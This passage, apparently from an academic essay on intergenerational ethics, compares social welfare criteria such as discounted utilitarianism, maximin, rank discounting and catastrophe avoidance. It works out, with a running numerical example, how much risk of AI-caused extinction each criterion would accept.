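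Only the dead face no risk at all, so the welfare of past generations can affect which risks the living should take. If the dead are left out, the ranking can change with the date of evaluation. Fleurbaey also shows that if society must accept every such improvement for a group that shares a risk when no one else is affected, the criterion is again essentially a weighted sum. In *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013) find one other way to make the dead irrelevant, a multiplicative formula that allows any degree of inequality aversion, but only if welfare stays within certain limits.

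### Avoiding a common catastrophe

A different multiplicative formula captures the preference for A over B. It gives each history a score of 1 − e⁻ᵏᵀ, where T is now total welfare and k measures how strongly society dislikes risk to that total. The formula is multiplicative because e⁻ᵏᵀ is the product of one factor for each generation. With k at 0.05, B, whose total is 40 or 10, is only as good as a certain total of 19.8, which is less than A's certain total of 25.

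*Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?* (Bommier and Zuber, 2008) connects this attitude with discounting. The multiplicative formula shows how the two could be compatible. It treats generations alike, because swapping their welfare levels within a history leaves the total unchanged. But later generations live only in long histories, where the total is already high and additional welfare counts for less. With the background hazard of 2.5% and everyone's welfare at 20, each generation's weight is 0.975 × e⁻¹, or 36%, of the weight of the one before. That is a discount rate of about 4% a year, although the hazard alone would justify only 0.1%.

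This heavy discounting does not make extinction more acceptable. In the running example, the highest acceptable AI risk is 1.2% under the multiplicative formula, slightly less than the 1.3% under the undiscounted sum. Under an ordinary discounted sum with a factor of 0.36, it would be 38%. The multiplicative formula gives low weight to small gains for people in a history that is already long, whereas an AI catastrophe would cut history short, which is the kind of outcome the formula penalises most. Analysts should therefore not apply to extinction a discount rate derived from catastrophe avoidance.

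Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, make a related comparison of discounted and multiplicative preferences in a growth model with pollution. When pollution does no harm, both can explain the same economy at the same interest rate, so we cannot use observed interest rates to choose between them. Méjean and colleagues summarise later work in which Bommier and colleagues found that the choice greatly affects how far to cut emissions when pollution can cause a collapse, which can be interpreted as human extinction.

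Fleurbaey rejects catastrophe avoidance as a principle. He suspects that it appeals to people because they worry that a disaster for one generation would endanger the next. An analyst who counts all future generations has already included that danger in the outcomes, so it needs no extra penalty. He also cites Ralph Keeney's point that avoiding common catastrophes means concentrating risk on some people, as A does, which conflicts with sharing risk fairly.

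The reply works well for the coin toss, where both generations exist whatever the outcome. It is less complete for extinction. Fleurbaey's theorem assumes a fixed population, so the analyst must again choose a welfare level for the generations that never exist.

### Piacquadio's reference allocation

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of equity is to take a weighted average of an ex ante and an ex post score, but Fleurbaey objects that this also combines their faults. In *The Ethics of Intergenerational Risk*, Piacquadio (2017) instead measures both kinds of inequality against a reference allocation, which is the fairest efficient way to share resources given the risks society faces.

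For example, suppose the first generation has 13 units of a good and can consume or invest each one. Each unit invested gives the next generation either 4 units or 1, with equal probability. Perfect equality would waste resources whenever the investment does well. Piacquadio therefore requires only that the first generation's consumption be as desirable as the lottery its successors face. If society values a lottery by the average square root of its outcomes, the first generation should consume 9 units and invest 4. Its successors then get 16 or 4 units. The square roots of these amounts average 3, so the lottery is as desirable as 9 units for certain.

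Two principles restrict how society may depart from the reference. Under ex ante equity, moving consumption from a generation below its reference level to one above its own is not an improvement if expected consumption stays the same. Under ex post equity, making a generation's consumption riskier than in the reference without raising its average is not an improvement. The parameter ρ sets society's aversion to the first kind of departure, and a separate parameter, γ, sets its aversion to the second.

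In the example, investment returns 2.5 units on average, which is a reason to invest more than 4. If the next generation is certain to exist and ρ is 2, the first generation should consume about 7.6. With a very high ρ, it should consume almost 9. Under expected utility, extreme aversion to inequality would instead have the first generation consume only 6.5, to match what its successors get if the investment does badly, even if that outcome were extremely unlikely. Piacquadio regards this as an unreasonable sacrifice for people who will probably be much richer.

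In an earlier version, *Fair Intergenerational Utilitarianism*, Piacquadio (2014) calls the fairness condition on the reference "interim egalitarianism". The condition compares each generation with the later ones that can still exist, given what has already happened. Piacquadio says it somewhat combines Diamond's concern for equal chances with Broome's and Fleurbaey's concern for equal outcomes.

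The risk of extinction lowers the weight on later generations. In the example, the next generation's weight is its probability of existing multiplied by 10/9, because it should get 10 on average in the reference while the first generation gets 9. With a survival probability of 97.5%, its weight is 1.08. Greater risk about how well later people will live can therefore raise their weight above the present generation's, even though they may not exist.

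Piacquadio admits that plans under this criterion can be inconsistent over time, but argues that basic principles of intergenerational equity make this unavoidable even without risk. A greater obstacle for AI policy is that the model takes the probability of extinction as given. The criterion ranks ways of sharing resources within one risky situation, but fast and slow AI development create situations with different chances of survival, and the criterion provides no way to compare scores across them.

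### How extinction disappears into an average

In the running example, we can apply the square root in the same three ways, with missing generations entered as 0. The discount weights are 0.4 for the first generation and 0.6 for all later ones together. The ex ante score of the fast path is

0.4 × √(20 − 15q) + 0.6 × √(20 − 20q)

because the first generation expects 20(1 − q) + 5q and each later generation expects 20(1 − q). The slow path scores 0.4 × √10 + 0.6 × √20 = 3.95, and the two are equal when q is 24.5%.

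For the expected sum ex post, we score each outcome separately. The slow path scores 3.95, the successful fast path scores √20, or 4.47, and the catastrophe scores 0.4 × √5, or 0.89. The break-even risk is (4.47 − 3.95)/(4.47 − 0.89), which is 14.6%. Squaring the three scores gives discounted versions of the equally distributed equivalent, which are 15.6 for the slow path, 20 for success and 0.8 for the catastrophe. The break-even risk is then 4.4/19.2, or 23.0%.

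| Criterion | Original example | Late catastrophe | Original, discount factor of 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted utilitarianism | 22.2% | 28.6% | 1.3% |
| Square root, ex ante | 24.5% | 30.9% | 1.5% |
| Square root, expected sum ex post | 14.6% | 17.9% | 0.7% |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 23.0% | 25.1% | 1.5% |

The ex ante figure is the highest because it averages extinction with survival. At a risk of 20%, each later generation's expected welfare is 16. The ex ante score would be the same if AI were certain to lower the welfare of all those generations from 20 to 16, a mild loss that would leave them better off than the first generation on the slow path. But no generation has a welfare of 16 in any possible future, because the later generations either all live at 20 or never exist.

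The square root makes this worse. It gives little weight to small losses from a high level, so a fall from 20 to 16 reduces the root by only 11%. If the analyst instead takes the root in each outcome before averaging, a 20% chance of losing everything reduces the expected root by 20%. Extra concern for the worse off was supposed to make extinction count for more, but it doesn't when the analyst averages first, because no later generation then appears badly off.

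The two ex post figures differ because, as Fleurbaey explains, the expected sum is averse to risk as well as inequality. Its aversion to risk accounts for most of its caution. The slow path falls only 12% short of success on the square-root scale, so the gain from speed looks small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. It falls 22% short when measured by the equally distributed equivalent. An analyst who prefers 14.6% to 23.0% should therefore defend the extra aversion to risk directly, since concern about inequality alone does not justify it.

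As with the hybrid criteria, the discount rate matters much more. At Stern's discount factor of 0.975, all three square-root criteria have a break-even risk of 1.5% or less.

### One person in two futures as two people

In *Evaluating intergenerational risks*, Asheim and Zuber (2016) avoid averaging an individual's welfare across futures by treating the individual in each future as a different person. A future individual with an equal chance of a good or a bad life counts as two possible people, each with a 50% chance of existing. Asheim and Zuber then have to decide how to treat inequality among all these possible people.

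Their criterion extends rank discounting to risk. It lines up every possible person from worst-off to best-off and gives each a width equal to that person's probability of existing. The score is

∫ e⁻ᵟʳ [u(x(r)) − u(c)] dr

where r is the position in the line, x(r) is welfare at that position, and c is the critical level. The integral runs from 0 to the expected number of people. The function u may give extra priority to low welfare, and δ here is the rate of discounting by rank. Someone who probably won't exist takes up little room in the line, and better-off people have less weight because they stand further along it.

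Asheim and Zuber work out the case in which population is constant until humanity dies out and welfare never falls. A later generation then has less weight because it is less likely to exist and because it is better off. As δ approaches zero, only the first reason remains, and the criterion approaches Stern's discounting for extinction.

In the running example, let c be 0, let u be welfare itself, and let one full generation's width reduce the weight by a factor of 0.6. The worst-off generation on the slow path lives at 10 for certain, and everyone after it in the line lives at 20. After rescaling, the score is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16. On the fast path, a generation at 5 with width q comes first, followed by endless possible people at 20. The score is

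5 × (1 − 0.6^q) + 20 × 0.6^q = 5 + 15 × 0.6^q

and this equals 16 when q is 61%.

The acceptable risk is so high because generations that never exist have no place in the line. At a risk of 61%, every later generation has only a 39% chance of existing, but the expected number of people at 20 is still infinite, so the line is as long as before. The fast path's only disadvantage is 0.61 of a generation at 5, whereas the slow path has a whole generation at 10. In the late catastrophe, the doomed generation lives at 15, and the criterion accepts any risk short of certainty. A critical level above 0 would change neither result, because it would lower both scores by the same amount.

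The problem remains even when the future is not endless. With the background hazard, the slow path has an expected length of 40 generations, but the break-even risk is still 61%, or 91% in the late-catastrophe case. Rank discounting at 0.6 gives almost no weight to anyone beyond the first ten or so places, so reducing the expected number of generations from 40 to 16 hardly affects the evaluation. In the original example, the break-even risk falls to 3.3% with a rank factor of 0.975 and to 1.3% without rank discounting.

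The criterion can favour extinction when life is getting worse. If one generation lives at 20 and nobody follows, the rescaled score is 8. Adding a generation at 5 lowers the score to 6.8, even though a life at 5 is worth living and the critical level is 0, because the worse-off generation gets the most weight and the better-off one now gets less. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge that raising the chance of extinction may be an improvement under their criterion when welfare is declining. They suggest that including people's concern for their descendants in welfare could help.

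They also point out that the criterion is neutral towards risk in population size. If everyone lives equally well, then under it forty generations for certain are as good as an even chance of twenty or sixty. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes would choose the certain forty.

*Evaluating Intergenerational Risks* (Asheim and Zuber 2015), an earlier version of the paper, explains the conflict with Fleurbaey. In the coin toss, policies A and B each contain two possible people at 20 and two at 5, all with a probability of one half. The lines are identical, so the criterion ranks the policies equally, whereas B is better by the equally distributed equivalent. The criterion compares a person with people in other possible futures, whom that person could never meet, just as it compares them with real contemporaries or successors. Asheim and Zuber suggest that one could instead calculate a rank-discounted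 score for each future separately and take the expected value, as Fleurbaey's approach would require.

Their criterion also makes later choices depend on futures that did not happen. If AI succeeds, the generation that would have lived at 5 in a catastrophe can still affect how planners rank the remaining options. Planners can ignore these unrealised people but may then abandon the original plan.

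### Whether people who may never exist have prospects

Diamond's case for ex ante fairness involves two people who both exist whatever the result of a coin toss, so the loser can be told that the procedure gave them the same chance as the winner. After an AI catastrophe, the later generations would not exist to be told this.

Even if later generations exist, it is doubtful that they have prospects today. Piacquadio calls it arbitrary to assume that unborn generations have preferences about risks that may be resolved before their birth, and assigns all the risk to society. Asheim and Zuber treat the people in different futures as different people. Both positions seem right for AI, since the pace of its development would affect who is born.

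One could reply that fairness concerns positions, not particular people. We can ask what society offers the tenth generation, whoever its members are, just as a government can plan fairly for next year's school pupils without knowing their names. This makes sense when the position is certain to be filled, but if it may stay empty, the analyst has to choose a welfare level for that case. Entering 0 gives the ex ante figure of 24.5%, but assigning 0 to a missing generation needs a separate defence, as it did under maximin. The alternative is to average only over futures in which the generation exists. Every later generation then expects 20 on both paths, so extinction has no effect on the comparison, and the break-even risk rises to 66.7%.

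*Universal social welfare orderings and risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) studies policies that affect who will exist as well as how well people live. It proves that no ranking can meet all three minimal requirements of fairness, social rationality and respect for people's preferences about their own risks. One solution is to give up the ex ante Pareto principle, which leads back to the expected equally distributed equivalent. Another is to stop ranking policies by an expected score, which allows fair ex ante criteria.

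Ex ante fairness is easiest to defend for people alive today. They exist on both paths, they face the AI risk themselves, and they have views about whether to take it. An analyst could therefore average first for the first generation only, and take the square root in each outcome for everyone later. With missing generations still entered as 0, the fast path scores

0.4 × √(20 − 15q) + 0.6 × (1 − q) × √20

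and the break-even risk is 15.5%, close to the 14.6% for the expected sum ex post. Nearly all of the difference between 14.6% and 24.5% therefore comes from giving prospects to generations that may never exist.

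## Checking a verdict before relying on it

A break-even risk can change a great deal even when the facts about AI stay the same, so an analyst should vary the assumptions behind a verdict before relying on it. Some checks catch arithmetic mistakes, and others show that the verdict depends on an unintended choice.

### Putting some risk on the slow path

The slow path has carried no AI risk so far, which flatters it if stagnation is dangerous too, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue. Suppose that, with probability r, history on the slow path ends after a first generation at 10. The discounted score falls from 40 to 40 − 30r, and the break-even risk becomes

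(10 + 30r)/45

which is 25.6% when r is 5%.

Under overtaking, the slow path used to rank higher at any positive q. Now the fast path ranks higher whenever q is no greater than r, provided r is below two thirds. If the risks are equal, later generations are equally likely to exist on both paths, so the paths differ only in the first generation's expected welfare, which is 20 − 15r on the fast path and 10 on the slow one.

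This also gives a check on the arithmetic. Under any sum of welfare, discounted or not, the break-even risk cannot be lower than r unless r is above two thirds, so an analyst who finds a break-even risk of 4% when r is 5% has made a mistake. The check does not work for averages. When r is 5%, averaging welfare over forty generations gives a break-even risk of 4.9%, because a doomed generation's welfare counts as the average for all of history.

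The expected minimum among people who live stays at 66.7%, because the lowest level on the slow path is 10 whether or not history ends early. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure is a poor guide to how much extinction risk to accept on the other path because it doesn't reflect extinction on the slow one.

A recurring danger can matter far more than a single one. Suppose the slow path leaves in place a 1% chance of extinction after each generation, in addition to the background hazard, and successful fast development would remove that 1% chance. The break-even risk then rises from 1.3% to 29.5% without discounting, but only from 23.2% to 24.7% with the benchmark's time preference. An undiscounted case for caution therefore depends heavily on the slow path staying safe.

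### Shrinking the gain

Doubling a generation's welfare is a very large gain, so the analyst should also try a smaller one. The analyst can reduce the gain from 10 to 2 either by replacing every 20 with 12 or by keeping the 20s and raising the first generation's welfare on the slow path to 18.

| Version of the example | Discounted, factor of 0.6 | Undiscounted, with background hazard | Expected minimum, missing left out |
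|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.2% | 1.3% | 66.7% |
| Slow path with r of 5% | 25.6% | 6.2% | 66.7% |
| Every 20 becomes 12 | 8.0% | 0.4% | 28.6% |
| First generation on slow path at 18 | 4.4% | 0.3% | 13.3% |

The last row has the lowest figures because a catastrophe still causes as large a loss as in the original example, whereas changing every 20 to 12 also reduces the value of the future at risk. If the gain is zero, the paths differ only in their risk, so the break-even risk should be zero. A positive figure then means that something other than the gain is favouring speed.

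In *Sustainable growth*, Asheim (2016) tests criteria by changing the economy instead of the size of a gain. He sets each criterion's parameters so that all of them recommend the same growth rate in one simple economy, then applies them to others. Three criteria do well: sustainable discounted utilitarianism, rank-discounted utilitarianism and Calvo's version of maximin with caring parents. In every economy he considers, each selects a single efficient plan that later generations would keep to, that responds to changes in productivity, and that never leaves later generations worse off than the present one.

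In the running example, the discounted sum with a discount factor of 0.902 and the expected minimum with an extinction penalty of 185 both give a break-even risk of 5%. But if the danger is permanent poverty, (20, 5, 5, …), the discounted sum gives 7.2% and the expected minimum gives 66.7%. Two criteria that agree about extinction may do so only because someone chose their parameters to fit that case.

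### Mistakes that are easy to miss

An analyst can easily count extinction twice by borrowing Stern's rate, which already stands for extinction risk, and also modeling natural extinction as a separate event. This applies the factor of 0.975 twice and doubles the break-even risk from 1.3% to 2.5%, as if humanity could expect to last about 20 generations instead of 40. The analyst can find this error by setting pure time preference to zero and comparing each generation's weight with its chance of existing. The tenth generation should have a weight of 80%. If it has 63%, the calculation counts extinction risk twice.

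Another mistake is to shift the welfare scale without shifting the value entered for missing generations. Suppose an analyst subtracts 5 from every welfare level but still enters missing generations as 0. The discounted break-even risk rises from 22.2% to 26.7%, because each lost generation now counts for 15 instead of 20. Entering the missing generations as −5 restores the original figure. To test any criterion that simply adds up welfare, an analyst can add the same amount to every entry, including those for missing generations, and check that the result stays the same.

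Standard formulas can shift the zero point unnoticed. Asheim, like many economists, converts well-being x into x¹⁻ᵑ/(1 − η). This is harmless in his models, where every generation exists and only differences matter. But if η is 2, the formula becomes −1/x, which is negative at every positive level of well-being, so a missing generation entered as 0 scores higher than any life. With the levels in the running example, endless 20s score −0.125 and the late catastrophe scores −0.067, so extinction would rank above success.

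Analysts who switch criteria can also change how they treat missing generations. The discounted benchmark of 22.2% counts missing generations as 0, whereas the expected minimum of 66.7% leaves them out, so comparing the two exaggerates the effect of switching to maximin. If both criteria count missing generations as 0, the figures are 22.2% and 50%. If both leave them out, the figures are 26.7% and 66.7%.

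The late catastrophe helps reveal such a mismatch. It raises the discounted figure to only 28.6% if missing generations count as 0, but to 80% if the analyst leaves them out. Asheim and Zuber avoid the ambiguity by recording "nobody exists" separately from a welfare level of 0. An analyst can do the same in a spreadsheet by leaving those cells blank until the criterion requires a number.

### Whether the next generation would keep to the plan

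A criterion is time consistent if the plan it ranks highest today still ranks highest after people have followed the first part of it. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, distinguish this from time invariance, which requires planners at every date to rank the futures ahead of them in the same way. Any two of time consistency, time invariance and Koopmans's stationarity imply the third.

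Asheim lists undiscounted, discounted and sustainable discounted utilitarianism as time consistent. He lists rank-discounted utilitarianism, Calvo's criterion and Chichilnisky's criterion as time inconsistent when each generation reapplies them. In *Rawls' Maximin Criterion and Time-Consistency*, Leininger (1985) studied a society whose generations have conflicting preferences and found that the best plan under maximin may or may not be time consistent.

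To test a verdict, we can move the choice one generation into the future. Suppose AI becomes available only to generation 2, which then faces the choice in the running example. Generation 1 lives at 10 whatever happens. The table shows how much risk each generation would want generation 2 to accept. Missing generations count as 0 except in the last row.

| Criterion | Judged by generation 1 | Judged by generation 2 |
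|---|---|---|
| Discounted utilitarianism | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Undiscounted, with background hazard | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Sustainable preference, α = 0.5 | 7.8% | 10.5% |
| Sustainable or rank-discounted | 15% | 20% |
| Expected minimum, missing left out | 0 | 66.7% |

The verdict under the expected minimum changes most. Generation 1 rejects any risk because it counts its own level of 10, so success cannot raise the minimum but a catastrophe would lower it to 5. Generation 2 has learned nothing new, but it accepts a risk of up to 66.7% because it leaves its predecessors out.

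Sustainable discounted utilitarianism fails here even though it is on Asheim's list of consistent criteria. The list covers only streams known with certainty, and Dietz and Asheim's plans became inconsistent because they averaged over possible futures. Conversely, an inconsistent criterion can still recommend a plan that nobody wants to abandon, as Asheim and Ekeland point out for rank-discounted utilitarianism in a standard growth model.

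When a plan fails the test, the analyst can look for the best plan that later generations would follow, as Asheim and Ekeland did for sustainable preferences. Economists call this sophisticated planning. In the example, generation 1 should choose its policy expecting its successors to take a 30% risk.

One could instead require later generations to keep the original plan, but Millner and Heal's examples suggest that this suits a fixed group of people better than a succession of generations. In one example, a planner divides an inheritance equally between twins. Ada spends her share quickly while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who came back ten years later would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, which most people would find unfair.

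In the other example, a country discovers oil that will last for generations. Millner and Heal expect each generation to decide how much to extract according to its own views, because earlier generations no longer have a say. The same seems likely for any limit on AI that must outlast the people who adopt it.

### When generations overlap

The running example treats each generation as a separate unit, but parents, children and grandchildren live at the same time. Quiggin (2008) argues in *Equity between overlapping generations* that discounting later generations therefore discriminates among people who are alive together. With 25 years between generations and pure time preference of 3% a year, the lifetime welfare of people aged 50 counts about twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's. The benchmark factor of 0.6 gives children 60% of the 50-year-olds'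 weight and grandchildren 36%.

Quiggin's proof assumes that people live for two periods, youth and old age. The first step moves one unit of welfare from generation 1 in old age to generation 2 in youth. Both are alive in that period, so if society gives equal weight to everyone alive at the same time, the change makes no difference. The second step moves the unit from generation 2's youth to its old age, which also makes no difference because its lifetime welfare stays the same. Repeating the two steps passes the unit to any later generation at full value, so anyone who accepts both steps must give all generations equal weight.

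Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, objects that this result relies heavily on people not discounting their own future. Suppose people discount it at 4% a year, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra unit (η = 1), and society weights generations equally. The best policy then gives 80-year-olds a tenth of what 20-year-olds consume. Shifting consumption towards youth raises the lifetime welfare of everyone except people who are already old. Equal consumption at all ages is best only if society discounts later generations at the same 4%.

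This is a serious problem for an analyst who measures lifetime welfare by people's own impatient preferences. It does not arise if the analyst measures how well each period of life goes and counts the periods equally. In that case, Quiggin's argument is a strong objection to pure time preference, but not to extinction discounting.

Quiggin repeated the argument in a blog post, *“Future generations” are already here* (John Q, 2012). A reader objected that a 25-year-old has more years left than a 50-year-old, and calculated that even with discounting, the younger person's remaining life is worth about 1.5 times as much. Another reader replied that Quiggin was comparing whole lifetimes, counted from birth.

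People's remaining lifetimes also matter when evaluating an AI catastrophe. Suppose people live for three 25-year periods, and each person alive today considers only their own future welfare, without discounting it.

| Periods left | Slow path | Fast path, no catastrophe | Catastrophe | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 20 | 5 | 66.7% |
| Two | 30 | 40 | 5 | 28.6% |
| Three | 50 | 60 | 5 | 18.2% |

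A first generation indifferent to its successors would accept a 66.7% risk, but that figure applies only to the oldest people alive. The youngest would accept little more than a quarter of that risk, even if they cared only about themselves. An analyst who finds that "the present generation" favours speed should check which age group's interests produced the result.

### Acting when criteria disagree

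Criteria may still disagree after the analyst has corrected every mistake. The analyst could give each criterion a weight and add up the scores, but fixed weights can make plans inconsistent over time. Suppose each generation gives equal weight to two rescaled discounted sums, one with the benchmark factor of 0.6 and one with Stern's 0.975. A safety project would lower generation 2's welfare and raise every later generation's by 1. Generation 1 would approve the project if it lowered generation 2's welfare by up to 5.0, but generation 2 would accept a loss of only up to 3.7. If the loss is 4, generation 1 will plan the project and generation 2 will cancel it.

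Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum of this kind is time consistent only if each view's weight changes over time in proportion to its discount factor. In the example, the weight on the impatient view would have to fall from 50% to 38% after one generation. Later planners would then have to accept weights that depend on when their ancestors started planning.

The analyst can also look for an option that is acceptable under several criteria. A middle path might give the first generation 15 and everyone later 20, with a smaller risk of the same catastrophe. It ranks above the original slow path at a risk of up to 12.5% under the benchmark, 50% under the expected minimum and 0.6% under the undiscounted sum with the background hazard. If careful development could reduce the risk to 0.5%, the middle path would rank higher under all three. But the strictest criterion always sets the limit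 on risk. Without the background hazard, adding overtaking would rule out the middle path at any positive risk, even if it ranked higher under every other criterion.

Reporting the whole range avoids both problems, but the range depends on which criteria the analyst includes. With the background hazard, the undiscounted and discounted sums give a range of acceptable extinction risk from 1.3% to 23.2%. Including the expected minimum extends the range to 66.7%, even though that criterion ignores how long humanity lasts. A policymaker who took the midpoint would accept a 34% risk of extinction instead of 12%.
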